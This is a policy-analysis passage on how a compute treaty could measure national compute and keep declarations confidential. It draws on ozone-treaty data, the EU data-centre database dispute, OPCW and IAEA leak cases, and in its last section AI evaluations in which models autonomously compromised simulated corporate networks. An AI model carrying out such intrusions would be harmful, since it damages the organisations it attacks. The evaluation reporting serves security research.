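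Eastern Europe had two producers in the tables, the Soviet Union and East Germany, so either could subtract its own output and find the other's. Their combined reported production of CFC-12 in 1986 was 73,300 tonnes. The accountants' survey had put Soviet and East European production at about 97,000 tonnes five years earlier, growing 18 percent a year. At that rate, production would have reached about 220,000 tonnes by 1986, three times the reported amount. For CFC-11, the same method overshoots by about 40 percent. Smaller producers missing from the tables may explain a little of the gap, and the two governments may have under-reported. Still, projecting a secretive country's output from a growth rate that looked reasonable seems to have produced a large error within a decade, and projections of China's compute could go wrong in the same way.

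### If the count had been close

None of this uncertainty affected the treaty's start, because the ratifiers passed the two-thirds threshold by 16 percentage points. They accounted for 83 percent of estimated world consumption, or about 946,000 tonnes. Their share would have fallen to two-thirds only if everyone else had consumed more than twice as much as UNEP believed. By May 1990, government reports had replaced several of UNEP's estimates and raised the world total by about 34,000 tonnes, or 3 percent. Even if non-ratifiers had consumed all of the extra, the ratifiers' share would have been almost 81 percent.

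A 3 percent correction could have changed the result of a closer count. Suppose UNEP's figures at the end of 1988 had put the ratifiers' share of consumption at 68 percent. If the added tonnes had all belonged to countries that had not ratified, the corrected share would have been 66 percent, just short of two-thirds. By the time of the correction, the treaty would have been in force for almost 17 months, and its members would already have had to hold their consumption to 1986 levels.

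Article 16 has no procedure for that situation. The best defence of the original finding would have been that the condition required only an "estimated" figure, and UNEP had made its estimate in good faith. A government that wanted to escape could have answered that the article does not specify which estimate counts, and that UNEP had guessed some countries' figures, used unweighted tonnes where it could have weighted them, and taken European data as a block. The drafters of a compute treaty could prevent this argument with a clause making the certification final whatever later data show.

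They could also choose a threshold that the ratifiers are unlikely to pass narrowly. American companies' chips alone would exceed a threshold of 60 percent, so American ratification would probably decide whether the threshold was met, much as European ratification did in 1988. The size of the American share makes it hard to hide, but it also means that the certifier would need only a rough figure at this threshold. At 80 or 90 percent, the result could depend on China's disputed share.

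## The European Union's data-centre database: published aggregates under legal challenge

The European Commission, the EU's executive, already collects data on the power demand and energy use of individual data centres. These figures are much closer to compute than the chemical figures that the ozone treaty's secretariat gathered. The Commission promised operators that each site's report would stay confidential and that the public would see only totals and averages. Journalists, legal scholars and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) argue that this promise conflicts with the public's right to environmental information.

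### What operators report

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 requires member states to make data-centre operators publish information about their energy performance, except where the law protects it as a trade or business secret. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) sets out the details and applies to any data centre whose servers, storage and network equipment have a combined rated power demand of at least 500 kilowatts (kW).

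The 500 kW threshold is low for AI hardware. If each H100 draws about 1.25 kW, including its share of the server's power, a site would need only 400 of them to qualify. A compute treaty with the same threshold would therefore miss very little AI compute.

By 15 May each year, operators must report on the previous calendar year. They give the site's name, owner, operator and local district, along with many measurements, including installed IT power, total energy use, the IT equipment's energy use, and water use. They also report a benchmark score for their servers' capacity, but the regulation lets them look it up by the part number of a server's central processor. The score therefore probably reflects little of what AI chips can do, and the power figures are a better guide to compute.

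Some operators of colocation data centres, where customers install their own servers in rented space, do not know what equipment their buildings contain. For the first two reporting rounds, an operator that could not gather enough data on server and storage capacity had to estimate how much of the floor space its figures covered. Operators may also collect customers' figures anonymously. A government adding up its national compute would have similar trouble counting the servers in rented space.

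The reports go to a European database, directly or through a national scheme. The Commission can read all of them, but each government can read only those from its own territory.

### What the law hides and what it publishes

Recital 12, one of the regulation's introductory paragraphs, gives two reasons why everything operators report to the database must stay confidential. The directive protects trade secrets, and it requires a database that is public "on an aggregated level". Neither reason supports such a broad conclusion. Some of the measurements may not be trade secrets, and a rule about what the database displays does not settle what officials must release on request.

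Article 5(5) requires the Commission and the member states to keep "all information and key performance indicators for individual data centres" confidential. It also classifies the reports in advance as information affecting operators' commercial interests. That is a ground for refusing requests under two access laws, one for EU institutions and one for national authorities that hold environmental information. Officials therefore have a reason to refuse a request before considering which measurement the person wants.

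The article binds officials and not operators. Recital 6 of the same regulation still expects operators to make their information public themselves.

Annex IV lists what the Commission must publish for each member state, with very uneven protection for small groups.

| Published for each member state | Minimum number of sites |
|---|---|
| Number of reporting sites, in total and in each size category | None |
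| Total installed IT power, energy use and water use | None |
| Average efficiency ratios for all reporting sites | None |
| Average efficiency ratios for each type or size of site | Three |

The three-site rule covers only the most detailed averages. If only one site in a small country reported, the national total would be that site's own energy use. The Commission would have to publish the figure under Article 5(2) and keep it secret under Article 5(5), and the regulation has no rule for which duty prevails.

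With two sites, each operator could work out the other's figures. One of the published ratios is power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. The national average gives more weight to sites that use more energy. In an invented country, two sites use 100 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year and have an average PUE of 1.4. The first operator knows that its own site used 40 GWh at a PUE of 1.25. The second site must have used 60 GWh, and its PUE is

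(1.4 × 100 − 1.25 × 40) / 60 = 1.5

Dividing 60 GWh by 1.5 shows that the second site's IT equipment used 40 GWh, an average load of about 4.6 megawatts (MW). If the site ran only H100s at full power, it would have about 3,700.

Size categories can reveal the approximate size of a large site even when several other sites report. Suppose a country has three sites in the 2–10 MW category and one in the top category, above 10 MW, and the published total is 60 MW. The three smaller sites account for between 6 and 30 MW, so the largest has between 30 and 54 MW. If one of the smaller sites is 8 MW, its operator could narrow this range to between 32 and 48 MW. A statistical office that applied a dominance or p-percent rule might well withhold the total, but Annex IV contains no such rule.

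As under the ozone treaty, the EU keeps company data confidential but not national totals. European governments would find it hard to argue that a national compute figure is highly sensitive when the Commission already publishes the combined power rating of each country's reporting data centres.

For now, the energy figures give only a rough idea of AI capacity. If E is a country's yearly data-centre energy use in kilowatt-hours, r its average PUE and w the power in kilowatts that each H100 needs, the number of H100s that could run all year is

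E / (8,760 · r · w)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The Commission put the EU's data-centre energy use in 2025 at 20.7 terawatt-hours (TWh), as Stanciuc (2026), in *Complaint accuses EU of hiding data centres’ energy and water use*, reported. With a PUE of 1.6, the European average in a March 2026 Commission draft, and 1.25 kW per chip, this would be enough for about 1.2 million H100s. Much of that energy actually goes to ordinary servers. The estimate would be much better for a small country whose only large data centre was an AI campus.

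### How the clause entered the law

The European Commission's first draft, *first phase of the establishment of a common Union rating scheme* (December 2023), already provided for publishing aggregates, but it had neither the confidentiality clause in Article 5(5) nor the recital on trade secrets.

At the start of 2024, Microsoft and DigitalEurope, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, each proposed the same new article in comments to the Commission. In April 2026, *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (Schmidt and Joyner, 2026) revealed that the final text contained this article almost word for word. *Copy, paste, govern*, which AlgorithmWatch wrote with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, also matched recital 12 to the companies' proposals.

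DigitalEurope wrote that storing the data with the Commission could lead to publication "in response to access requests from competitors and NGOs". Microsoft also warned that campaign groups could obtain the raw data, and wanted the restriction to cover national authorities as well as the Commission. The concern about competitors is plausible, because a rival could easily use a site's power figures to estimate its chips. Campaign groups, however, are interested in a site's water and electricity use, which is the kind of information environmental access laws exist to provide.

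The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An official who spoke anonymously added that the Commission had received many comments on the topic and adopted a text reflecting them. The 2023 draft partly supports the Commission's claim, since it would not have shown individual reports on the database's public pages. But officials would still have had to consider each request for those reports under the ordinary access laws, and the added clause was meant to prevent that. Microsoft said it supports greater transparency while protecting confidential business information.

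The clause has also affected national policy. In early 2025, a senior Commission official emailed national authorities to remind them that they were obliged to keep individual sites' data confidential. In Germany, according to AlgorithmWatch, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the trade association Bitkom have lobbied for the same secrecy, arguing that German law should match the EU's. Cloud companies could similarly use a compute treaty's confidentiality annex to resist unrelated national disclosure rules. Drafters could guard against this by stating that the annex protects only the declarations and leaves other duties to publish unchanged.

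### Secrecy without full reporting

Commission officials fear that operators would stop reporting if the public could see each site's data, according to sources quoted by Schmidt and Joyner. Even with site data kept confidential, only about 770 facilities, or 36 percent of those eligible, had reported by April 2026. The Commission considered only 80 percent of the reported data accurate and reliable.

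Nobody knows how many operators would have reported without the confidentiality clause, which has applied since the first reporting round, so the low response does not prove that secrecy is useless. Some operators may not have trusted the clause. The Uptime Institute (2026), which advises the data-centre industry, found that confidentiality concerns were hindering collection and that many operators had left out some or all of the required data. The IMF's currency survey is mostly voluntary and still gets a much better response, so a long record of keeping data confidential may encourage reporting more than a clause in a new law does.

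Missing reports make the published totals much too low. If the sites that did not report were as large on average as those that did, the true total would be about 2.8 times the published one. The 2023 draft put the EU's data-centre consumption at 76.8 TWh in 2018, and the 20.7 TWh published for 2025 is only 27 percent of that. Britain was still a member in 2018, and sites below 500 kW do not have to report, but these differences in coverage seem unlikely to explain most of the gap.

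As in the IMF's survey, a change in coverage can look like a real trend. Stanciuc reports increases of 26 percent in electricity use and 52 percent in water use, but notes that the data are incomplete.

A gap of this size could easily bring a compute treaty into force by mistake. In the earlier hypothetical world of 100 units, A holds 55 and the threshold is 60 percent. If A ratifies alone and declares everything, while the other countries count only 36 percent of their 45 units, A appears to hold 77 percent of the world's compute. Governments would therefore need the power to compel reports from companies, or at least independent estimates for the missing sites. They would also need a way to check the reports they receive. The Commission's March 2026 draft mentions auditing only as something to consider in a later review.

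### The challenge to the clause

Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Their main concern was the Aarhus Convention, a treaty on access to environmental information that the EU joined in 2005. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the committee that oversees the convention, said he could not recall a comparable case in two decades. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, called the clause a clear violation.

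Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam said that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection. A company may have a good reason to hide the power rating of a new AI site but a weak one to hide how much drinking water an old site uses. The basic problem with Article 5(5) is that it treats both the same way. The clause may also conflict with the directive it is supposed to implement, which makes publication the rule and trade secrets the exception.

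On 19 May 2026, 35 MEPs wrote to the environment commissioner, Jessika Roswall, asking for the clause's removal. They argued that the Commission had failed to weigh commercial confidentiality against the public interest (Joyner and Schmidt, 2026, *MEPs demand Commission scrap ‘unlawful’ secrecy on data centre environmental footprint*). The Commission was revising the regulation and seemed set to keep the clause largely intact.

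Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom in the Netherlands, tested the secrecy by asking authorities in all 27 member states for the full set of measurements and the Commission for a sample. Its *Data Centre Silence* (2026) describes a year of trying every lawful means and meeting "a wall of silence". One request to the Commission would in principle have covered the whole database, but asking every government meant that a single sympathetic national authority or court could have made part of it available.

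In late September 2026 Lighthouse took the matter to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that the Commission is breaching all three rights the convention guarantees: access to information, participation in decisions and access to justice. It argues that people cannot participate usefully in a decision about a nearby data centre if officials refuse to release the figures they hold on its water and electricity use. According to Stanciuc, the committee was due to decide in November whether the complaint was admissible. The committee is not a court and cannot strike down an EU regulation, but a finding against the EU would help anyone challenging a refusal before a judge.

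The dispute is also political. Jahangir (2026) reported in *Europe's AI Ambitions Meet the Data Center Backlash* that more than 100 groups planned protests in 15 European countries in November 2026 to demand a moratorium on new data centres. A treaty body that collected data on the same buildings would probably attract requests from the same groups, even if its purpose had nothing to do with water or electricity bills.

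### Labels for individual sites

The European Commission has responded to demands for openness by proposing a public label for each reporting data centre. Its March draft, *establishment of a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), would keep Article 5(5) but exempt information on the label, in the form shown there.

*Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, describes a revised draft from July. Each site gets a grade from A to G for PUE and another for water use per unit of IT energy. A PUE of 1.15 or less earns an A, and one above 1.90 earns a G. The label also covers matters such as where the energy comes from and whether the site is ready to supply waste heat to others.

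The grades are ratios, so they do not show a site's size. A site that uses 12 GWh in total and 10 GWh for its IT equipment has a PUE of 1.2, and so does one that uses 1,200 GWh and 1,000 GWh. Lighthouse objects to the label for this reason, since neighbours want to know how much water a site uses as well as how efficiently it uses it. The same feature is an advantage for a compute treaty, because a government could publish the efficiency of every site without revealing its national compute, although public labels would also help outsiders compile a list of sites.

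The European Commission published the final version, *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026), on 21 September. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then had two months to object, according to Telecompaper's *EU approves data centre energy labelling scheme*. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026) urged MEPs to object by 9 November, naming Article 5(5) as the main target. In October, the Commission's *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres* (2026) still described the scheme as proposed. If neither institution objects, the first labels are due by 15 August 2027.

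### When a compute figure becomes environmental information

A government could calculate its compute declaration from the energy reports its data centres already file. This would be cheap, and inspectors could check the result against electricity supply. But the Aarhus Convention expressly lists energy among the factors that make information environmental, so the reports would be open to requests even if the declaration were not. Anyone who obtained them could repeat the government's calculation.

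A count of chips taken from purchase records is less closely related to the environment than energy data and would be easier to withhold. Drafters who wanted secrecy would therefore do better to define the declaration in chips and use energy data only as a check. Some risk of disclosure would remain, because inspectors' notes on a site's power supply would still contain energy data.

Neither the United States nor China has joined the Aarhus Convention, so the two largest holders of compute would not face this claim at home. It could still be used in Europe to seek their figures. If a treaty let all parties read all declarations, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, every EU government that joined would hold the American and Chinese figures, and each would have its own access law and courts. Secretariat-only access would avoid most of this risk if the secretariat's archives had legal immunity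 like the IMF's.

Article 5(5) justifies secrecy solely on the basis of commercial interests, a fairly weak ground in EU law because national authorities cannot use it to withhold information on emissions into the environment. Exhaust from a data centre's back-up generators clearly counts as an emission, though electricity drawn from the grid may not, and the database records how much energy those generators supply.

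Defence, public security and international relations are stronger grounds for refusing disclosure. National authorities can rely on them even for information on emissions, although they must still weigh the public interest in disclosure. EU institutions do not have to weigh that interest once they have shown that release would harm defence or international relations. A foreign government's declaration, handed over on a written promise of secrecy, would fit these grounds well, as would the figure for a military computing site. The water use of a commercial data centre would not fit them, and a government that labelled every data-centre record a security matter would invite the objection that Irion made to the commercial clause.

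The compute treaty should therefore state in its own text that its reasons for secrecy are defence and international relations. Treaties that the EU has joined rank above its ordinary legislation, which is why a clause in a Commission regulation is open to challenge under the Aarhus Convention. If the EU joined the compute treaty, a confidentiality rule in it would at least have the same rank as the convention, though the largest compute holders might not agree to such a rule.

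A security exemption can also be too broad. Under the March and July drafts of the rating scheme, operators of data centres that serve defence and civil protection would not have to report. The Commission would never receive their figures, so no access request could obtain them. This matters little in a scheme for grading energy efficiency, but in a compute treaty a government could lower its declared share by moving chips into exempt buildings. Exempting the figures from disclosure, rather than from reporting, would keep them secret and still let the certifier count the chips.

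## Leaks and accusations of leaking at the chemical and nuclear inspectorates

Access laws cover only open requests for data. A secret figure can also get out when an employee hands it over, a foreign intelligence service steals it, a government that received it passes it on, or an official mentions it in public. The OPCW and the IAEA, the chemical and nuclear inspectorates, have between them faced all four, or at least accusations of them.

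### The Douma documents

In April 2018 an attack killed dozens of people in Douma, a Syrian town then held by rebels. The OPCW sent a fact-finding mission, whose final report of 1 March 2019 found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack had involved a toxic chemical, probably chlorine. About ten weeks later, a website run by academics critical of the OPCW published what appeared to be an internal engineering assessment of two gas cylinders from the scene. It argued that the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft, which would have pointed away from the Syrian government.

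The OPCW's *Report of the Investigation into Possible Breaches of Confidentiality* (2020) calls the author Inspector A. He had helped the mission from a command post in Damascus but was not a member of it. His later tasks included making an inventory of the secret information about the cylinders. In July 2018 he contacted companies about an engineering study without permission, and the mission's leader told him to stop approaching outsiders. He recruited university professors instead and told them, wrongly, that the OPCW had engaged them. A senior official who did not know about the leader's instruction then gave him written permission, on his assurance that he would share only public material.

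Inspector A met the professors twice while on leave, gave them a USB drive and exchanged drafts with them through his personal Gmail account. Investigators found that the drive held documents and images classified "highly protected", the OPCW's top level of secrecy. He also showed his assessment to at least seven colleagues who had no need to see it. The OPCW's need-to-know rule did not stop him, because his work gave him a legitimate reason to handle the files.

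Inspector B left the OPCW at the end of August 2018 but kept discussing highly protected information about Douma with former colleagues, some of whom were not entitled to it. He knew about Inspector A's assessment before it appeared online. As late as August 2019, he was asking staff to join his campaign against the final report.

Both men saw themselves as correcting a flawed finding. Inspector B wrote to the Director-General to challenge it. Inspector A told officials he was surprised by the publication but happy that his information was finally public. In January 2020 he told an informal meeting of UN Security Council members that the final report contradicted what the team had understood in Syria.

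The OPCW answered that neither man had seen most of the evidence. The mission did most of its analysis in its last seven months, when it also consulted three outside experts and received laboratory results. By then Inspector A had stopped supporting it and Inspector B had left after agreeing in writing to an interim report. A separate OPCW team concluded in January 2023 that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinders. The inspectors' case looks weak in hindsight, but an employee who is wrong may still leak out of conviction.

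An employee of a compute secretariat could have the same motive if the secretariat announced that the ratifiers had reached 60 percent and the employee thought it had underestimated the compute of states outside the treaty. The employee would have to reveal national figures to persuade anyone, and the secretariat could hardly reply without revealing more of them, whereas the OPCW could at least point to a long published report. Drafters could reduce the temptation to leak by letting staff take objections to auditors already cleared to read the declarations.

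### What the inquiry could not establish

The Director-General opened an inquiry in July 2019 that ended in February 2020. The Deputy Director-General led it with two outside investigators, according to OPCW (2020). They interviewed 29 people, including current and former staff, and examined email records. Both inspectors refused to cooperate, although they had a duty to do so. Inspector A did not respond to an invitation to review the draft report, and Inspector B set conditions that the OPCW said were inconsistent with its procedures.

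The inquiry found that both inspectors had deliberately committed serious breaches of the confidentiality rules. It did not establish who gave the assessment to the website, because it had too little evidence against either man and Inspector A would not say whom he had shown the document to. Numbered copies would probably not have helped identify the source, because Inspector A had written the document himself. An employee who types national compute figures into a private note would leave equally little trace.

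The arrangement also had an obvious weakness, since the OPCW's second most senior official was judging two of the organisation's critics. The report defends the Douma investigation at length, which was unnecessary for showing that secret files were on a USB drive. In a compute treaty, an outsider should probably lead any inquiry into staff who dispute a certification.

Afterwards the OPCW announced more compulsory training and a yearly statement in which staff acknowledge their confidentiality obligations. It also began reviewing its code of conduct and comparing its confidentiality rules with those of six other international organisations. These measures may prevent carelessness, but both inspectors had signed secrecy agreements and already knew the rules. The published list of measures includes no technical ones, such as blocking staff from copying secret files to removable drives.

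### Penalties and their limits

Under the OPCW policy on confidentiality, any unauthorised disclosure is a breach, regardless of intent or harm. The Director-General must investigate if a member state alleges a breach or if there are reasonable grounds to suspect one. When a preliminary review finds a case against a serving employee, the Director-General can withdraw access to information, stop the person's pay or order a suspension until the investigation ends.

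An employee found responsible faces ordinary staff discipline. The penalties are lighter for someone who has already left, whom the Director-General can censure in writing, bar from working for the OPCW again, or strip of financial entitlements such as those in its provident fund. Both Douma inspectors had left before the inquiry began, and the published report announces no penalty for either.

Criminal prosecution is harder to arrange because staff have legal immunity for their official work, and that immunity can continue after they leave. The Director-General may waive it only if the breach was serious, the inquiry has identified who was responsible, and the breach caused damage. A member state then has to take legal action "to the extent possible". If the leaker lives in a country that has not joined the convention, the Director-General can seek approval to encourage that country to act,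 but cannot require it to.

The requirement of damage would work badly in a compute treaty. A government that bought China's figure from a staff member would keep quiet, and China might never be able to show the harm. Drafters could allow a waiver for any deliberate disclosure of a declaration. They could also require each party to make such disclosure a crime before the secretariat receives any figures.

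A state whose secrets leak is unlikely to be compensated, because the convention's Confidentiality Annex exempts the OPCW from liability for breaches by its staff. The exemption protects a fairly small organisation from claims it could never pay, but the state that trusted it bears the loss.

The state can take a dispute with the OPCW to the Confidentiality Commission, a panel of 20 people nominated by governments, four from each of five regions. The panel tries to mediate. If mediation fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can give a binding ruling only if the dispute is between two states and both have agreed to one. Companies cannot bring cases.

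Under the OPCW's policy, a government that appears to have leaked confidential information must explain how it handled the information and take legal action where it can. The Director-General can also bring the matter to the Executive Council. The government does not automatically lose access to other states' secrets, but a compute treaty could usefully add that penalty if it let parties read one another's declarations.

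### The hacking attempt in The Hague

In October 2018 the Dutch defence ministry announced that its military intelligence service had disrupted an attempt to hack the OPCW that April. It said that four Russian military intelligence officers had travelled to the Netherlands on diplomatic passports for the operation, and that the authorities had expelled them. Russia denied the accusation. At the time of the attempt, the OPCW was analysing the nerve agent from the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England, and was about to send its team to Douma.

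Russia belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so it already had a right to other members' routine declarations. If the Dutch account is correct, Russia was probably looking for information that the OPCW's secretariat does not share with members. If only a compute treaty's secretariat could see national compute totals, all of them would be withheld from members, which would make that secretariat a more attractive target than the OPCW.

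The Dutch service's role also shows that a treaty body depends heavily on its host country. A small secretariat is unlikely to have its own counter-intelligence officers, so it needs a host that can detect foreign spies and has little interest in reading the files itself. Neither the United States nor China would trust the other to leave the files unread. A smaller country might be acceptable to both, though each would ask how closely its intelligence service worked with the other side.

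### What the IAEA tells other states

The IAEA comes closer than the OPCW to limiting access to its secretariat. Under its standard safeguards agreement, a state reports its nuclear material and gives the agency design information about its facilities. The agency may not pass this information on, but it may give its Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states, the specific information needed to implement the agreement. It can also publish summaries of a state's nuclear material if the board decides to and the state agrees.

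In an ordinary year, the public mostly sees a general conclusion about whether nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use. A compute certification limited to whether the ratifiers have reached the threshold would be very similar.

This secrecy is harder to maintain when the agency suspects a problem, because it has to explain its doubts to the board. Its reports on Iran have given details including the number and type of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. One widely reported estimate is that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent when Israel first attacked in June 2025.

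The IAEA's confidential reports rarely stay confidential for long. The agency circulated one to member states on 13 November 2026, and the Associated Press saw it that day, according to Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*. Reuters also saw it, as its article *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) shows. Staff could have leaked the report, but the timing suggests that at least one of the governments that had just received it showed it to journalists.

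Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Vows Legal Action over IAEA Confidential Report Leak* quotes Kazem Gharibabadi, then Iran's ambassador in Vienna, as saying that Iran had objected to leaks for more than two decades. He blamed the amount of detail in the agency's reports and the way it distributed them. Both complaints are reasonable, although other governments can hardly judge a suspected violation without some detail.

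A compute secretariat would face a similar choice if it doubted a declaration. Drafters could restrict it to telling the parties whether the doubt might change the result. In the invented world of 100 units, suppose A, B, C, D and E have ratified and hold 94. An error in D's declared 6 units could not bring the ratifiers' share below 60 percent, so the staff would not need to mention the doubt. If only A and C had ratified, with 63 units, the staff would have to say that the finding was uncertain, but they could still withhold the figure in question.

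### Iran's accusation

In June 2025 the IAEA and Iran accused each other of misusing secret documents. On 9 June the agency's Director General, Rafael Grossi, said Iran had secretly obtained and analysed confidential agency papers some years earlier. A report to member states on 31 May had cited "conclusive evidence" of this, according to Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* (2025).

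Three days later, Iranian outlets published papers from a large cache that Iran said it had taken from Israel. According to Ynetnews' *Iran publishes ‘sensitive’ Israeli documents, alleges IAEA-Israel collusion*, Iranian sources claimed that the cache showed "complete coordination" between the agency and Israel, and that someone had secretly passed Israel classified Iranian communications with the agency. The same day, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its non-proliferation obligations. The accusation became much more serious after Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June. Fair Observer's *Iran Demands IAEA to Answer for Its Alleged Security Blunder* (2025) describes it as a charge that the agency had revealed information that allowed Israel to strike.

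The published evidence was much weaker than the charge. According to Shafaq News' *IAEA director-Israel collaboration* (2025), it included alleged records of meetings between Grossi and Merav Zafary-Odiz, a former Israeli envoy to the agency, and a request for an "immediate meeting" on 10 May 2016. In 2016 Grossi was Argentina's ambassador to the agency, and he did not become its head until December 2019. Even if the records are genuine, they show contact between two diplomats, not the transfer of Iranian facility data.

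Israeli newspapers were predictably dismissive. Israel Hayom's *Iranian media claims first leak from documents allegedly stolen from Israel* (2025) found no concrete evidence in the documents. The Jerusalem Post thought that Iran, which was facing condemnation by the agency's board, wanted to discredit Grossi and his critical reports.

Iran's official letters are better evidence that the charge was weak. Mohammad Eslami, the head of its atomic energy organisation, sent Grossi four letters between 13 and 22 June, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). In them he accused Grossi of negligence, inaction and complicity in the attacks, but not of giving Israel information. If Iran had proof of a leak, these letters would have been an obvious place to mention it.

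When reporters asked about the cache Iran had taken from Israel, Grossi said that the agency had seen press reports but had received no official communication, according to The New Arab's *Information obtained by Iran 'seem to refer' to Israeli nuclear research site*. He said the information seemed to concern Soreq, an Israeli research centre that the agency inspects. His reply did not address the charge that Israel had received Iranian secrets.

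The agency could not have fully disproved that charge, because nobody can show that a file was never copied. Iran later offered a different version, that Israel had monitored the agency, according to Channel8's *Tehran Publishes Leaked Data, Claims Israel Monitored UN Nuclear Watchdog*. If that is true, Iranian data could have reached Israel without Grossi's help. Iran's intelligence minister, Esmail Khatib, also claimed that the cache gave the coordinates of Israeli military sites and that Iranian missile units had received them. His claim is unproven, but it illustrates the danger of handing over lists of sites.

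Iran also complained about Grossi's public remarks. He told interviewers that the country's 60 percent enriched uranium was still there, some of it under rubble. Iran's mission in Vienna called such remarks an unauthorised disclosure of safeguards information, according to IMNA's *Iran Protests Grossi’s Disclosure of Sensitive Nuclear Information*. Whether he breached confidentiality is debatable, because his words were vague and governments were anxious to know where the uranium was.

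The OPCW policy makes the Director-General directly responsible for investigations, which would create a conflict of interest if the complaint were about an interview the Director-General had given. A compute treaty would need someone other than the head of the secretariat to investigate such a complaint.

### When a state stops reporting

Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a law enacted in July 2025. Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). Those concerns may have included suspicion of leaks, but the strikes would probably have damaged cooperation anyway.

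Inspectors have still not returned to the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026 and damaged more nuclear facilities, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. In its November report, the IAEA said it was increasingly concerned about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared in 2025 but had not let inspectors visit. Iran replied that it could not discuss inspections while the US president was threatening further attacks. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November.

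A government that did not want a compute treaty's threshold met could delay the treaty by alleging a leak and refusing to send more figures. The certifier would soon be working with old data. Drafters could make this tactic much less effective with a rule that the certifier uses the state's last declaration, increased by an agreed growth rate, until an inquiry is over. This estimate would be rough, but a state that thought it unfair could replace it by resuming its declarations.

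### Matching safeguards to routes

No single safeguard covers every way a figure can get out.

| Route | Case | Most useful safeguards | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | Douma | Few readers, no removable drives, criminal penalties | A figure someone remembers |
| Intrusion by a state | The Hague, 2018 | Offline storage, deletion after certification | Theft from the declaring state itself |
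| Receiving government | IAEA reports in the press | Fewer recipients, marked copies, loss of access | Paraphrase and rounding |
| Official disclosure | Grossi's interviews | Agreed wording, an outside investigator | Pressure to explain a disputed result |

Limiting the number of readers is the most broadly useful step. If each reader has the same small chance p of leaking in a year, and readers act independently, the chance of at least one leak among n readers over t years is

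1 − (1 − p)ⁿᵗ

Suppose p, the chance that any one reader leaks in a given year, is half a percent, a rate invented for illustration. With four readers, as in the IMF's currency survey, the chance of a leak is about 2 percent in one year and 18 percent in ten. With one reader in each of 190 governments, it is 61 percent in the first year. The advantage of a small group is probably smaller than these figures suggest, since a foreign intelligence service would concentrate on the four people, though four people are also much easier to vet and protect.

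Marked copies help to trace a leak. The secretariat could give each recipient a version with slightly different final digits. If A's compute were 11,483,217 H100-equivalents, changing the last three digits would alter the figure by less than 0.01 percent, and the digits in a leaked copy would identify its recipient. But a leaker who knew about the method could say "about 11.5 million". Journalists who have seen a confidential report also usually describe it rather than reproduce it, and the description may not include the altered digits. The certifier would have to keep the unaltered figures for its calculation.

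A secretariat that certifies a compute threshold can delete its records more readily than a weapons inspectorate can. Weapons inspectors need old records to spot changes, but the secretariat has no further use for the declarations once its finding is final. It could keep them for a short period in which parties may challenge the result, perhaps 90 days, and then destroy them so that a later hack could not expose them.

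Staff would still remember the figures, and nobody could check their addition afterwards. If the treaty later capped each party's compute, the secretariat would also need new declarations. Each government could keep a copy of its declaration in case of a dispute, but it might be tempted to present a different figure. A cryptographic seal made at the time of the original declaration would reveal the change.

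### A small secretariat's network

Offline storage has become more important because AI systems have become much better at breaking into networks. The British government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates AI models, reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy, a simulated company network, in every completed run without human help. In April, the institute had announced the first model to complete its simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy had stronger security, and its builders had not planted a way in.

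According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, the institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and the fastest took just over five hours. An older OpenAI model failed every time.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A treaty secretariat would presumably have someone monitoring its systems. But an intelligence service might well have a capable model without safeguards, and a new organisation with a few dozen staff could easily have a weaker network than one that specialists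 had spent months securing.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses faster and more cheaply. One of their tools was reportedly used to breach the European Commission, a far larger organisation than a compute secretariat would be.

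Cheap remote attacks also weaken the protection the OPCW had in 2018, when the Dutch authorities could expel four officers because they had come to The Hague in person. Someone who attacks from another country for a few hundred dollars can't be expelled and can try again the next day.

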